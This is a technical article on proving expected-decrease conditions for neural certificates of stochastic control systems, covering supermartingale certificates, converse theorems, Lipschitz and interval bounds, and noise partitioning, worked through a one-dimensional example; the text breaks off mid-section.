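# Verifying expected-decrease conditions of neural certificates for stochastic neural control systems

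## The control loop, the certificate and the tools for bounding a network

A control system consists of a process, such as a drone in flight or a swinging pendulum, and a controller that observes the state of the process and chooses an action. In a neural control system, the controller is a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). Such controllers often do well in tests, but an untested state might still lead to a crash. A neural certificate is a second network used to rule out such failures. It assigns a number to each state, and if the numbers meet certain conditions, a theorem guarantees a property of the system, for instance that it reaches a goal. When random disturbances act on the system, the main condition is that the number must decrease in expectation, meaning on average, from each step to the next. Verification means proving that this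 condition holds at every state.

Certificates predate neural networks. Control theorists built them by hand, or restricted them to polynomials so that optimisation software could search for them. The polynomial methods work only for polynomial systems and scale badly with the number of state dimensions (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023, *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*). Neural certificates don't have to be polynomials. However, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a learned certificate carries no guarantee by itself, because training only approximates the function that the theory requires.

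### The closed loop

Time runs in discrete steps. In state x the controller π outputs an action u = π(x). A random disturbance ω, which follows a known probability distribution, acts at the same moment, and the dynamics function f combines all three into the next state:

x' = f(x, π(x), ω)

This is called the closed loop because each step's output is the next step's input. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses a pendulum as one of its two test cases. There, x holds the angle and angular velocity, u is a torque, and ω adds a little random noise to both state variables. The controller has two hidden layers of 128 units each, and the certificate has one hidden layer of 128 units. Both networks are tiny by current standards.

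The model assumes that the states form a closed and bounded set, that f and π change at a limited rate as their inputs change, and that the components of ω are independent of one another. The most important assumption is that the verifier knows f and the distribution of ω. A proof therefore covers the model, and it applies to the real machine only as far as the model fits it. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap statistically. Its monitor watches the deployed system and raises an alarm once the observed changes in certificate value fit the proved condition too poorly, with a user-chosen limit on the probability of a false alarm.

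### From a fall on every step to a fall on average

Chatterjee and colleagues define a certificate as a function from states to real numbers whose defining conditions imply the property to be proved. The classic example is the Lyapunov function, which proves that a system without noise settles at a resting point. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, suggests thinking of it as stored energy, because it is lowest at the resting point and decreases along every path nearby. For a closed loop x' = g(x) with resting point x*, a Lyapunov function V must satisfy V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*.

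Noise breaks this in two places. A system that random pushes keep disturbing will generally not sit still at a point, so the goal becomes a target set, a small region around the point. And an unlucky push can raise V on any given step, so the fall has to hold on average. The expected-decrease condition for reaching a target set is

E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the target,

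where E is the average over ω and ε is some fixed positive number. (What this implies about probabilities is the subject of the next section.) The fixed ε also has a practical use. Lechner and colleagues note that the usual stochastic version of a Lyapunov function has to equal exactly zero throughout the target, which is awkward to demand of a trained network. Their condition drops that demand and asks for a slightly stricter fall outside the target instead.

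In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot climbing a hill starts at distance 10 from its goal. On each step it moves 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and slips back by 0.01 with probability 1/4. Let V be the distance to the goal. V rises on a quarter of all steps, so it is not a Lyapunov function, but its expected change is −0.005 on every step, so the expected-decrease condition holds with ε = 0.005. Suppose the hill is steeper between distances 7 and 3, making slips more likely there. Any increase in the slip probability on that stretch violates the condition for ε = 0.005, even though the rest of the route is unchanged.

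### A running example

The sections that follow return to one system small enough to work out by hand. It has a single state variable x between −1 and 1, with

x' = x + u + w, u = −0.5x, w uniform on [−0.1, 0.1].

The controller is a network with one weight, −0.5, and w corresponds to ω. Substituting u gives x' = 0.5x + w, so each step halves the state and then adds a little noise. The next state is always within 0.6 of zero, so the system stays within its bounds. The target set is |x| ≤ 0.2, and the certificate is V(x) = |x|. The certificate is also a neural network, with one hidden layer of two units, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the standard activation function.

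The true expected decrease takes three lines. Suppose x > 0.2. Then 0.5x is more than 0.1, so x' = 0.5x + w is positive whatever the noise, and V(x') = 0.5x + w. The average of w is zero, so the expected next value is 0.5x. By symmetry the same holds for x < −0.2, and the expected decrease everywhere outside the target is

|x| − 0.5|x| = 0.5|x|, which is at least 0.1.

The condition therefore holds with ε = 0.1. It does not need to hold inside the target, and it fails at x = 0, because V is 0 there and its expected next value is 0.05.

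The noise here is small enough that V also falls on every step outside the target, since |x'| is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1. But the worst-case fall is only 0.5|x| − 0.1, which approaches zero at the edge of the target. At x = 0.21 it is 0.005, while the average fall is 0.105. This difference matters for verification because every method in this field loses part of the margin to approximation error.

### Why neither a formula nor sampling will do

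A few lines of algebra proved the expected-decrease condition for every state in the running example. No such algebra is available for general f, π and V, yet the verifier still has to prove an inequality about an expected value at infinitely many states.

Verifying the decrease condition is difficult even without noise, because it must hold at infinitely many states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, treat the noise-free problem as a claim about the sign of one function, V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), over a whole box of states. Checking many points, or searching hard for a violation, does not prove such a claim. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example from image recognition. They ran a gradient-based search of 200 steps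 with 10 random restarts for a small change that would make a network misread a handwritten eight, and found none. An exhaustive search then found a change of the permitted size that made the network read the eight as a "two".

Without noise, a verifier can write the condition as a formula and pass it to an off-the-shelf solver. Noise adds an integral at each state, and as Chatterjee and colleagues explain, the solver would then need a closed-form expression for the expected value of a network. Nobody knows whether one exists in general. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) computes exact output probabilities for ReLU networks when the input density is piecewise polynomial. It cuts the input space into polytopes on which the network is linear, cuts those into simplices, and adds up the integrals over them. The same method would work for an expected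 value, but the number of pieces can grow very fast with the size of the network, and in a closed loop the pieces change with x.

There is also evidence that no algorithm can integrate ReLU networks much faster than random sampling in the worst case. In *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025) encoded Boolean formulas as ReLU networks with three hidden layers, so that integrating the network would show whether the formula has a solution. Any algorithm that beat their bound on the rate of convergence would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that solving such formulas takes, in the worst case, about as long as trying every assignment. Random sampling matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. For networks with one hidden layer, the same paper gives fast integration algorithms. The hardness result concerns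 the worst case for networks whose width grows with the number of variables, so it does not rule out good bounds for the low-dimensional noise in typical benchmarks.

Sampling, however, gives only statistical confidence about the expected value of V at the states sampled. If we draw 100 noise values at one state of the running example outside the target and average V(x'), the values lie in a range of width 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true mean, then bounds the probability that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by 0.05 or more at about 4 in a million. More samples shrink this bound but never make it zero. Some checks of learned certificates accept this kind of evidence, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes recent work in which safety over a finite time holds with high probability. *Certifying Almost-Sure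 Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that, for general unknown Markov decision processes (models in which actions and chance together determine the next state), samples alone cannot certify that the system reaches its goal with probability 1, so some prior knowledge of the model is needed.

Because the expected-decrease condition is an inequality, a verifier doesn't need the exact expected value. A guaranteed upper bound is enough if it lies below V(x) − ε. Verifiers compute this bound mostly with two tools for bounding networks.

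### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant of a function g is a number L such that

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

so that the output changes by at most L per unit change of input. Research on certificates usually measures distance by the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, as Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) do in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. The constant lets a verifier carry knowledge from one state to its neighbours. If V(0.5) = 0.5 and L = 1, then V lies between 0.4 and 0.6 at every state within 0.1 of 0.5, with no further evaluation.

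Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant takes the least computation when done layer by layer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the rule that the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. ReLU has constant 1, so the bound for a ReLU network is the product of the weight matrices' constants. In the 1-norm, the constant of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any column.

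For V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, the product rule gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, but the true constant is 1. The first layer sends x to the pair (x, −x), so a unit change in x moves the pair by 2, and the layer's constant is 2. The second layer adds the two units and has constant 1, so the product is 2. This bound is too large because the product rule allows for both units responding at once, when only one is active at any nonzero x.

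Losses like this can multiply with depth. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call the product bound arguably the most popular one for large networks but warn that it can be overly conservative. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks, and verifiers have to accept some overestimation.

### Interval bound propagation

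Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from a box of inputs and pushes it through the network one layer at a time, keeping at each layer an interval that certainly contains every value each unit can take. Gowal and colleagues give the formulas. Describe the box by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. An increasing activation such as ReLU is easier still: apply it to both ends of each interval. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

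On the box [0.4, 0.6], IBP bounds V exactly. The first layer gives [0.4, 0.6] for x and [−0.6, −0.4] for −x, ReLU turns these into [0.4, 0.6] and [0, 0], and their sum is [0.4, 0.6]. On the box [−0.1, 0.3], the bound is loose. The first layer gives [−0.1, 0.3] and [−0.3, 0.1], ReLU turns these into [0, 0.3] and [0, 0.1], and their sum is [0, 0.4], but the true range of |x| is [0, 0.3]. The upper bound is too high because IBP treats the two units as independent, although they depend on the same x and cannot both be positive.

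Even so, IBP gives a tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant here. With V(0.1) = 0.1 at the centre of the box, a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a radius of 0.2, the Lipschitz bound is only [−0.3, 0.5]. Badings and colleagues report that IBP is generally the tighter of the two. They use it to bound V over each small cell of states, and use Lipschitz constants for the harder problem of bounding how far the expected next value can move within the cell. Gowal and colleagues found that IBP can be quite weak on arbitrary networks, but that training a network with the IBP bound in its loss function makes the bound tight.

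The loss of dependence affects the closed loop as well as V. For x in [0.4, 0.6], the controller outputs u in [−0.3, −0.2], and adding the intervals gives x + u in [0.1, 0.4]. But x + u equals 0.5x, whose true range is [0.2, 0.3], a third as wide. Li and colleagues avoid much of this widening by propagating linear functions of x instead of plain intervals, so that the x in the state and the x inside the controller can partly cancel.

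## What the expected-decrease condition says and what it proves

The expected-decrease condition covers a single step, but engineers want guarantees about whole trajectories, such as that a pendulum comes upright or that a drone reaches its landing pad without hitting a wall. Researchers derive these guarantees from the condition using martingale theory, the part of probability theory that studies processes with a known average drift. They use three main certificates, which differ in where V must fall, how much it must fall, and what guarantee follows.

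### Ranking supermartingales: reaching the target

Lechner and colleagues took the ranking supermartingale (RSM) from research on programs that make random choices, where researchers use it to prove that a program terminates. For a control system, an RSM is a continuous, nonnegative function V that satisfies the expected-decrease condition with the same ε > 0 at every state outside the target, including those the system rarely visits. A continuous function on a closed and bounded state space has a minimum, so the verifier can make V nonnegative by adding a constant, which doesn't affect the decrease.

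If V is an RSM, the system reaches the target with probability 1 from every starting state x₀, and the expected number of steps is at most V(x₀)/ε. To prove this, let T be the number of steps until the state first enters the target. Let Xₜ be the value of V at time t, frozen from time T onwards. Each step before T lowers the expected value by at least ε, and later steps change nothing, so

E[Xₜ₊₁] ≤ E[Xₜ] − ε · P(T > t).

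Adding up the first n steps gives

0 ≤ E[Xₙ] ≤ V(x₀) − ε · [P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n − 1)],

where the left-hand inequality holds because V is never negative. The sum in brackets therefore stays below V(x₀)/ε however large n becomes. For a variable that counts steps, the full infinite sum equals E[T], so E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε. A variable with a finite mean is finite with probability 1, so the system does reach the target.

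In the running example, V(x) = |x| and ε = 0.1, so the bound from x = 1 is 10 steps. The system takes about 2.9 steps on average to reach the target. Without noise, it would move from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125, entering the target at the third step. With noise, it enters at the second step a quarter of the time. The bound is loose because it uses the smallest average decrease in V, which is 0.1 at the edge of the target, for every step. From x = 1, V decreases by 0.5 on average.

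A proportional condition gives a better bound in the running example. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates whose expected value must shrink by a fixed factor instead of a fixed amount. In the example, V halves in expectation at each step and exceeds 0.2 outside the target, so P(T > t) is at most 5 · (1/2)ᵗ. Summing these bounds, with each capped at 1, gives an expected time to reach the target of at most 4.25 steps.

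Lechner and colleagues also bound the chance of a long wait. Markov's inequality gives P(T ≥ t) ≤ V(x₀)/(εt). If V never changes by more than c in one step, Azuma's inequality gives a bound that shrinks exponentially:

P(T ≥ t) ≤ A · exp(−tε² / (2(c + ε)²)), with A = exp(εV(x₀) / (c + ε)²).

Their theorem sets c to the largest distance the state moves in one step, which is correct if V has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as |x| does. A steeper V needs a larger c. Exponential decay can still be slow. In the running example, c = 0.6 and the exponential bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 375 steps.

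### Reach-avoid supermartingales: reaching it safely

An RSM gives no information about the route. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added conditions on the level of V, so that the system has to climb a long way to become unsafe. For a required probability ρ < 1, a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) is a continuous function V such that

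- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state;
- E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − ρ), for one fixed ε > 0.

For ρ = 0.9, V has to grow tenfold before the system can be unsafe. The decrease condition doesn't apply to states where V exceeds 1/(1 − ρ), because a trajectory that reaches one already counts as a failure in the proof.

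The proof uses the maximal inequality for nonnegative supermartingales. If X₀, X₁, … is such a process and λ > 0, then

P(Xₜ ≥ λ for some t) ≤ E[X₀]/λ.

To prove this, we freeze the process as soon as it reaches λ. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, so its expected value at any time n is at most E[X₀]. That expected value is also at least λ times the probability that the process has reached λ by time n, because the process is never negative. Dividing by λ and letting n go to infinity gives the inequality.

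Now take a RASM V and an initial state x₀, and set λ = 1/(1 − ρ). Follow V(xₜ) along the trajectory until one of two things happens. If the state enters the target while V is below λ, set the process to 0 for good. If V reaches λ first, set it to λ for good. Both replacements leave the value the same or lower it, so the process still falls by at least ε in expectation on every step before it stops. By the argument for RSMs, it stops after a finite number of steps with probability 1. By the maximal inequality, it stops at λ with probability at most V(x₀)/λ ≤ 1 − ρ. With probability at least ρ it therefore stops at 0, which means that the system has entered the target without V ever reaching λ, and so without visiting an unsafe state. (The appendix by Žikelić and colleagues omits the factor 1/ε from the bound on the expected stopping time. The theorem survives, since it needs only a finite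 bound.)

Suppose the system in the running example starts in |x| ≤ 0.4 and the states with |x| ≥ 0.9 are unsafe. Scaling the old certificate to V(x) = 2.5|x| makes it at most 1 on the initial states and at least 2.25 on the unsafe ones. This proves ρ = 1 − 1/2.25, or about 0.56. The true probability is 1, because the next state from |x| ≤ 0.4 always lies within 0.3 of zero. A better certificate equals 2.5|x| up to |x| = 0.55, rises linearly to 100 at |x| = 0.9, and stays at 100 beyond that. The next state from any safe state lies within 0.55 of zero, so the steep part does not affect the expected value, and the decrease holds with ε = 0.25. This certificate proves ρ = 0.99.

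The price is a steeper function: its Lipschitz constant is about 282 instead of 2.5. Some steepness is unavoidable. If the initial and unsafe sets are a distance d apart, V has to climb from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ) over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least

ρ / ((1 − ρ)d).

With d = 0.5, this is 198 for ρ = 0.99 and almost 20,000 for ρ = 0.9999. Verification that relies on Lipschitz constants therefore gets harder as the probability to be proved rises, which is why Badings and colleagues work with the logarithm of the certificate.

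Žikelić and colleagues measured how much the extra conditions help. As a baseline, they trained an ordinary RSM, rescaled it to be at most 1 on the initial states, and computed a probability from its lowest value on the unsafe set, as with 2.5|x| above. On a two-dimensional system, they proved a probability of 83.4% with the baseline and 93.3% with the RASM. On the inverted pendulum, they proved 47.9% with the baseline and 92.1% with the RASM. On a task with two obstacles, the baseline failed and the RASM gave 90.4%. The baseline's training had no term to push V up on the unsafe set, so any high values there arose by chance.

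### Stochastic barrier functions: staying safe for a while

Some systems have no target and only need to stay safe. If the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded, an unlucky push will eventually throw the system out, so no positive probability of staying safe forever is provable. A finite horizon of H steps makes the problem meaningful again. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, train networks to be stochastic barrier functions. Such a function B satisfies, for some constants γ ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0,

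- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- B(x) ≤ γ at every initial state;
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
- E[B(x')] ≤ B(x) + β at every safe state x.

The last condition covers the whole safe set and allows the expected value to rise. The system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least 1 − (γ + βH).

Mathiesen and colleagues take this bound from earlier work, but it follows quickly from the maximal inequality. Freeze the state at its first unsafe value and define, for t from 0 to H,

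Yₜ = B(xₜ) + β(H − t).

Over one step, B rises by at most β in expectation, while the second term falls by exactly β. So Y is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at no more than γ + βH. If the state becomes unsafe at any time up to H, Y is at least 1 at that time. The maximal inequality with λ = 1 therefore implies that the probability of becoming unsafe by time H is at most γ + βH.

The second term in Y allows for future rises in B, and over a long horizon it can reduce the bound to zero. In the running example, suppose the initial states are |x| ≤ 0.2, the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 0.9, and B(x) = |x|/0.9. The largest expected rise is at x = 0, where |x| grows by 0.05 on average, so β is about 0.056 and γ about 0.22. The bound is 0.5 for H = 5 and falls to zero at H = 14. However, the system never becomes unsafe, which can be proved with a different barrier that is 0 up to |x| = 0.55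 and then rises linearly to 1 at |x| = 0.9. Every step from a safe state lands where this barrier is 0, so β = γ = 0 and the bound is 1 for every horizon.

When β = 0, the barrier's safety guarantee no longer depends on the horizon and is the same as that of a RASM with no target and ε = 0, as Žikelić and colleagues point out. Proving that the system reaches a target requires a positive ε, because with ε = 0 a system that never moved would satisfy the decrease condition.

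### Staying in the state space and staying in the target

The RSM and RASM theorems assume that the state space is compact (closed and bounded) and that the dynamics never leave it. Compactness gives V a highest and a lowest value, and allows a verifier to cover the space with a finite grid. The proofs fail if the dynamics can leave the state space. V is undefined outside it, so Cao and colleagues call the expected value ill-defined in that case. A neural network still returns a number there, which can hide the problem, because low values at unchecked states outside the space would make the expected value at a state inside it misleadingly low.

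The assumption that the system stays inside the state space often fails. For example, Gaussian noise can push a system out of any bounded set. Cao and colleagues describe a fix for RASMs, which is to also require V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) everywhere outside the state space. Leaving the state space then counts as a failure, and the same proof works. The requirement is only needed at outside states that the system can reach in one step from inside, because what happens after a failure doesn't matter.

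Mathiesen and colleagues stop the process when it leaves a compact set X, but they require the barrier function B to satisfy B ≥ 1 only at the unsafe states inside X. If X itself is the safe set, B = 0 satisfies all the conditions as printed, which would imply safety with probability 1 even when noise can push the state out of X. The proof above works if B ≥ 1 also holds at the states outside X that the process can reach in one step.

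Lechner and colleagues want to prove stability, that is, that the system eventually reaches the target and stays there. An RSM proves only that the system reaches the target, so they also assume that the target is closed under the dynamics, meaning that from any state in the target, the next state is also in the target, whatever the disturbance. The running example satisfies this assumption for the target |x| ≤ 0.2, because the next state is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 away from zero. The assumption fails for the smaller target |x| ≤ 0.15, because the next state can be 0.175 away from zero.

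Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, object that this assumption takes for granted much of what a controller is supposed to achieve. For a pendulum, it amounts to assuming that the controller can already keep the pendulum upright against every disturbance. Their stabilizing RSM does without it. Let Δ be the longest distance that the state can move in one step, and L a Lipschitz constant of V. For some positive M, ε and δ, they require

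- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- an expected fall of at least ε at every state where V(x) ≥ M, including such states inside the target;
- V(x) ≥ M + LΔ + δ at every state outside the target.

By the last condition, the states with V(x) ≤ M form a core inside the target. The RSM argument shows that the system reaches the core with probability 1 from anywhere. When it steps out of the core, V is at most M + LΔ, and to leave the target V must climb to M + LΔ + δ while its expected value falls on every step. By the maximal inequality this happens with probability at most

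p = (M + LΔ) / (M + LΔ + δ) < 1.

A system that leaves the target returns to the core with probability 1, and its chance of leaving again is then at most p. The probability that it leaves N times is at most pᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows, so with probability 1 the system eventually enters the target and stays there.

The gap LΔ can be much larger than the proof needs. Since V rises by at most L per unit of distance, the last condition forces the target to contain every state within Δ of the core. In the running example Δ = 0.6, although the system moves that far only at the ends of the state space. No function V can therefore satisfy the conditions for the target |x| ≤ 0.2, even though that target is stable. The proof needs only a bound on V one step after leaving the core. With V(x) = |x| and M = 0.06, the expected value of V falls wherever |x| ≥ 0.06, and from the core the next state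 is at most 0.13 away from zero. V is at least 0.2 outside the target, so the system leaves the target with probability at most 0.13/0.2 = 0.65, and stability follows.

### When a certificate must exist

This example shows that a system can have a property for which no certificate of a given kind exists. This makes a failed verification harder to interpret. The property may be false, the learner may have found a poor candidate, the verifier's bounds may be too loose, or the property may hold without a certificate of that kind. A converse theorem, which proves that a certificate exists whenever the property holds, rules out the last explanation.

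No such theorem holds for RSMs in full generality. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) give the counterexample of a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. The gambler eventually falls into debt with probability 1, but the expected number of tosses until then is infinite. An RSM would imply that this number is finite, so this process has none.

The gambler's wealth is unbounded, but on a compact state space an RSM exists whenever the dynamics are continuous and never leave the space, and the system reaches an open target with probability 1 from every state. To construct one, let the process stop at random inside the target, with a probability that is positive everywhere in the target and shrinks continuously to zero at its edge. Let V(x) be the expected number of steps before it stops, starting from x. The process cannot stop outside the target, so each step there reduces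 the expected number of remaining steps by exactly one, and the decrease condition holds with ε = 1. Compactness keeps V finite and continuous, because the chance of stopping within some fixed number of steps has a positive minimum over all states. If a network's output stays within 0.25 of V everywhere, it still falls by at least 0.5 in expectation at each step outside the target, and large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact set this closely.

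For reaching a target safely with probability ρ < 1, the converse theorems are recent. They use a slightly different certificate v, which is high where the system is likely to succeed. For a discount factor α < 1, it satisfies

- v(x) ≥ ρ at every initial state;
- v(x) ≤ α · E[v(x')] at every safe state outside the target;
- v(x) ≤ 1 in the target and v(x) ≤ 0 at every unsafe state.

Let τ be the number of steps the system takes to reach the target safely, or infinity if it never does. If v is bounded, applying the second condition repeatedly gives v(x) ≤ E[α^τ], where α^∞ = 0. This expectation is at most the probability of success, so the conditions prove the property. Conversely, E[α^τ] is itself a certificate if it is at least ρ on the initial states, and it approaches the success probability as α approaches 1. In the running example without unsafe states, E[α^τ] from x = 1 is about 0.971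 for α = 0.99 and 0.997 for α = 0.999.

For a single initial state whose success probability exceeds ρ, some α close enough to 1 always works. With infinitely many initial states, the required α might get arbitrarily close to 1, so that no single value works for all of them. Cao and colleagues listed this case as open in 2025. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, 2026) proves that a single α works under four assumptions: the next state depends continuously on the present one, the safe and target sets are open, the initial set is compact, and the success probability is strictly above ρ at every initial state. If a trajectory reaches the open target at step k, then a trajectory from a nearby initial state with the same disturbances also reaches it by step k. E[α^τ] therefore cannot drop suddenly as the initial state varies, so the required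 α cannot jump up. On a compact set, the required α then has a largest value, which is below 1.

The resulting certificate may still have jumps, which a neural network with standard activation functions cannot closely approximate. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) removes the jumps but needs stronger assumptions. The safe set must be bounded, and all states reachable from it in one step must lie in a compact set, which excludes Gaussian noise. The noise must also spread out the next state, so that the probability of landing in a region of small volume is uniformly small. Additive noise with a bounded density on every state variable meets this requirement, but noise on only one of two variables does not, because the next state then lies on a line, which has zero volume.

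Under these assumptions, Xue approximates the discontinuous certificate from below by continuous functions. These functions are close to the certificate except on a region of small volume, which by assumption hardly affects the expected value. Subtracting a small constant from the approximation leaves a positive margin in every condition. This margin allows a second approximation by a polynomial, and the same reasoning works for a neural network.

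Cao and colleagues turn a RASM V into a discounted certificate by setting v = 1 − (1 − ρ)V. The same formula also turns Xue's continuous v into a RASM. Solving for V gives V = (1 − v)/(1 − ρ), which meets all four RASM conditions if every state outside the safe set counts as unsafe. In particular, if α · E[v(x')] exceeds v(x) by at least some positive s, then V falls by at least s/(1 − ρ) in expectation wherever v is nonnegative, that is, where V ≤ 1/(1 − ρ).

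Reaching and avoiding are special cases of ω-regular properties, which also include requirements such as "visit the charging station infinitely often". Abate and Ichtchenko split every ω-regular property into safety conditions and the task of reaching, with probability 1, regions that the system never leaves. The split also works on continuous state spaces, but their complete certificates cover only countable ones, and for a required probability below 1 they are complete only up to an arbitrarily small error.

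None of these theorems limits the size of the network. The Lipschitz constants of Xue's continuous approximations may have to grow as the margin shrinks, with no stated bound, so a certificate might exist but be too steep for a practical verifier. An example from Xue and Ong suggests that bounds closer to the true probability need polynomials of higher degree. In simulations of a two-dimensional system, the success probability was 0.8445 from the worst initial state tested. With a form of the certificate that needs no discount factor, a polynomial of degree 10 was enough to prove a lower bound of 0.75, while 0.80 took degree 12 and 0.83 took degree 20.

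Training a small network can fail to produce a valid certificate even where one is known to exist. On a two-dimensional predator-prey model, Cao and colleagues found polynomial certificates for a success probability of 0.90. They also trained networks with two hidden layers of 4 or 8 units, checking them with a grid and Lipschitz constants, but found no valid certificate in 10 rounds of training. The theorems don't establish whether those networks were too small, badly trained, or correct but too steep for the check to verify.

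## Bounding the expected value over the noise

To reduce the expected-decrease condition from infinitely many states to finitely many, a verifier can lay a grid over the state space and let each grid point stand for the states around it. At each grid state x̃, Lechner and colleagues check the stricter condition

E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < V(x̃) − τK, with K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1),

where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. No state x is further than the mesh size τ from its grid point x̃. Between the two, the action changes by at most L_π · τ, so under the same noise the next state changes by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ and its certificate value by at most L_V times as much. V(x) itself changes by at most L_V · τ. These changes add up to at most τK, so if the stricter condition holds at x̃, V also falls in expectation at x. In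 the running example L_V = 1 (the true constant of |x|), L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, which gives K = 2.5. The expected value on the left is still an integral over the noise, and the verifier needs an upper bound on it at every grid state.

### Splitting the noise into cells

At a fixed grid state the action π(x̃) is fixed too, so only the noise varies. The verifier divides the noise space into cells C₁, …, Cₖ and uses

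E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] ≤ Σᵢ P(ω ∈ Cᵢ) · sup {V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)) : ω ∈ Cᵢ}.

The inequality holds because replacing V by its largest value on each cell cannot lower the average. These largest values are hard to compute exactly, so Badings and colleagues bound them from above with IBP. For each cell, the verifier propagates the box of noise values through f to get a box of next states, then propagates that box through V and keeps the upper end of the resulting interval. It multiplies this upper end by the cell's probability and sums over all cells. The sum is still a valid upper bound if IBP overestimates the largest values, but it is looser.

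If the noise is added to the state, the first step only shifts the box. Other dynamics need an interval version of f, which can lose information. In the pendulum benchmark of Badings and colleagues, the noise on the angular velocity also moves the angle within the same time step, but the box of next states does not capture the relation between the two changes.

The bound converges to the true expected value as the cells shrink. IBP turns a box of next states into an interval no wider than the box's width times the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, so halving the cells' width in every dimension roughly halves the error. If the noise takes only finitely many values, the verifier needs no cells, because the expected value is a finite sum of certificate values weighted by their probabilities.

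In the running example, w is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. Split this range into n equal cells, each 0.2/n wide with probability 1/n, and take a state x ≥ 0.2. The next state 0.5x + w is never negative there, so IBP is exact and the largest value of V on each cell is at the cell's right end. The right end lies 0.1/n above the cell's midpoint, and the midpoints average to zero. The bound is therefore 0.5x + 0.1/n, which is too high by exactly 0.1/n. The true fall at |x| = 0.2 is 0.1, and the cells use up part of it:

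| Noise cells n | Error 0.1/n | Margin left at \|x\| = 0.2 | τ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | no τ works |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.0396 |

With a single cell, the verifier uses the worst noise value, so it checks whether V decreases on every step. At the edge of the target, this worst-case decrease is zero. Ten cells recover most of the difference between the worst case and the average. More than ten hardly help here, because τ would stay below 0.04 even with infinitely many cells. Far from the target, one cell is enough. At x = 1, the true expected decrease is 0.5, and one cell gives a lower bound of 0.4.

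Lechner and colleagues tested how tight such bounds are on a trained certificate for the pendulum. They drew 100 random states, computed the bound at each for several partition sizes, and compared it with the average of V over 1,000 sampled next states. A modest number of cells gave a tight bound, and the bounds converged to the sampled averages as the partition became finer. The comparison is evidence only of tightness, because soundness has to be proved from the inequality.

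Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a lower bound on the expected value, obtained by replacing each supremum with an infimum, which helps interpret a failed check. In the running example with one noise cell, the check at x = 0.2 fails even for τ = 0, and a verifier that used only the upper bound would treat this state as a real violation. The lower bound there is 0, which is below V(0.2) = 0.2, so the test is inconclusive. The verifier should split the noise further rather than refine the state grid, which would not help.

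### One weight for all cells

Lechner and colleagues first published the bound in a coarser form, with the largest weight of any cell in place of each cell's own weight:

E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] ≤ Σᵢ m · sup {V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)) : ω ∈ Cᵢ}, where m is the largest weight.

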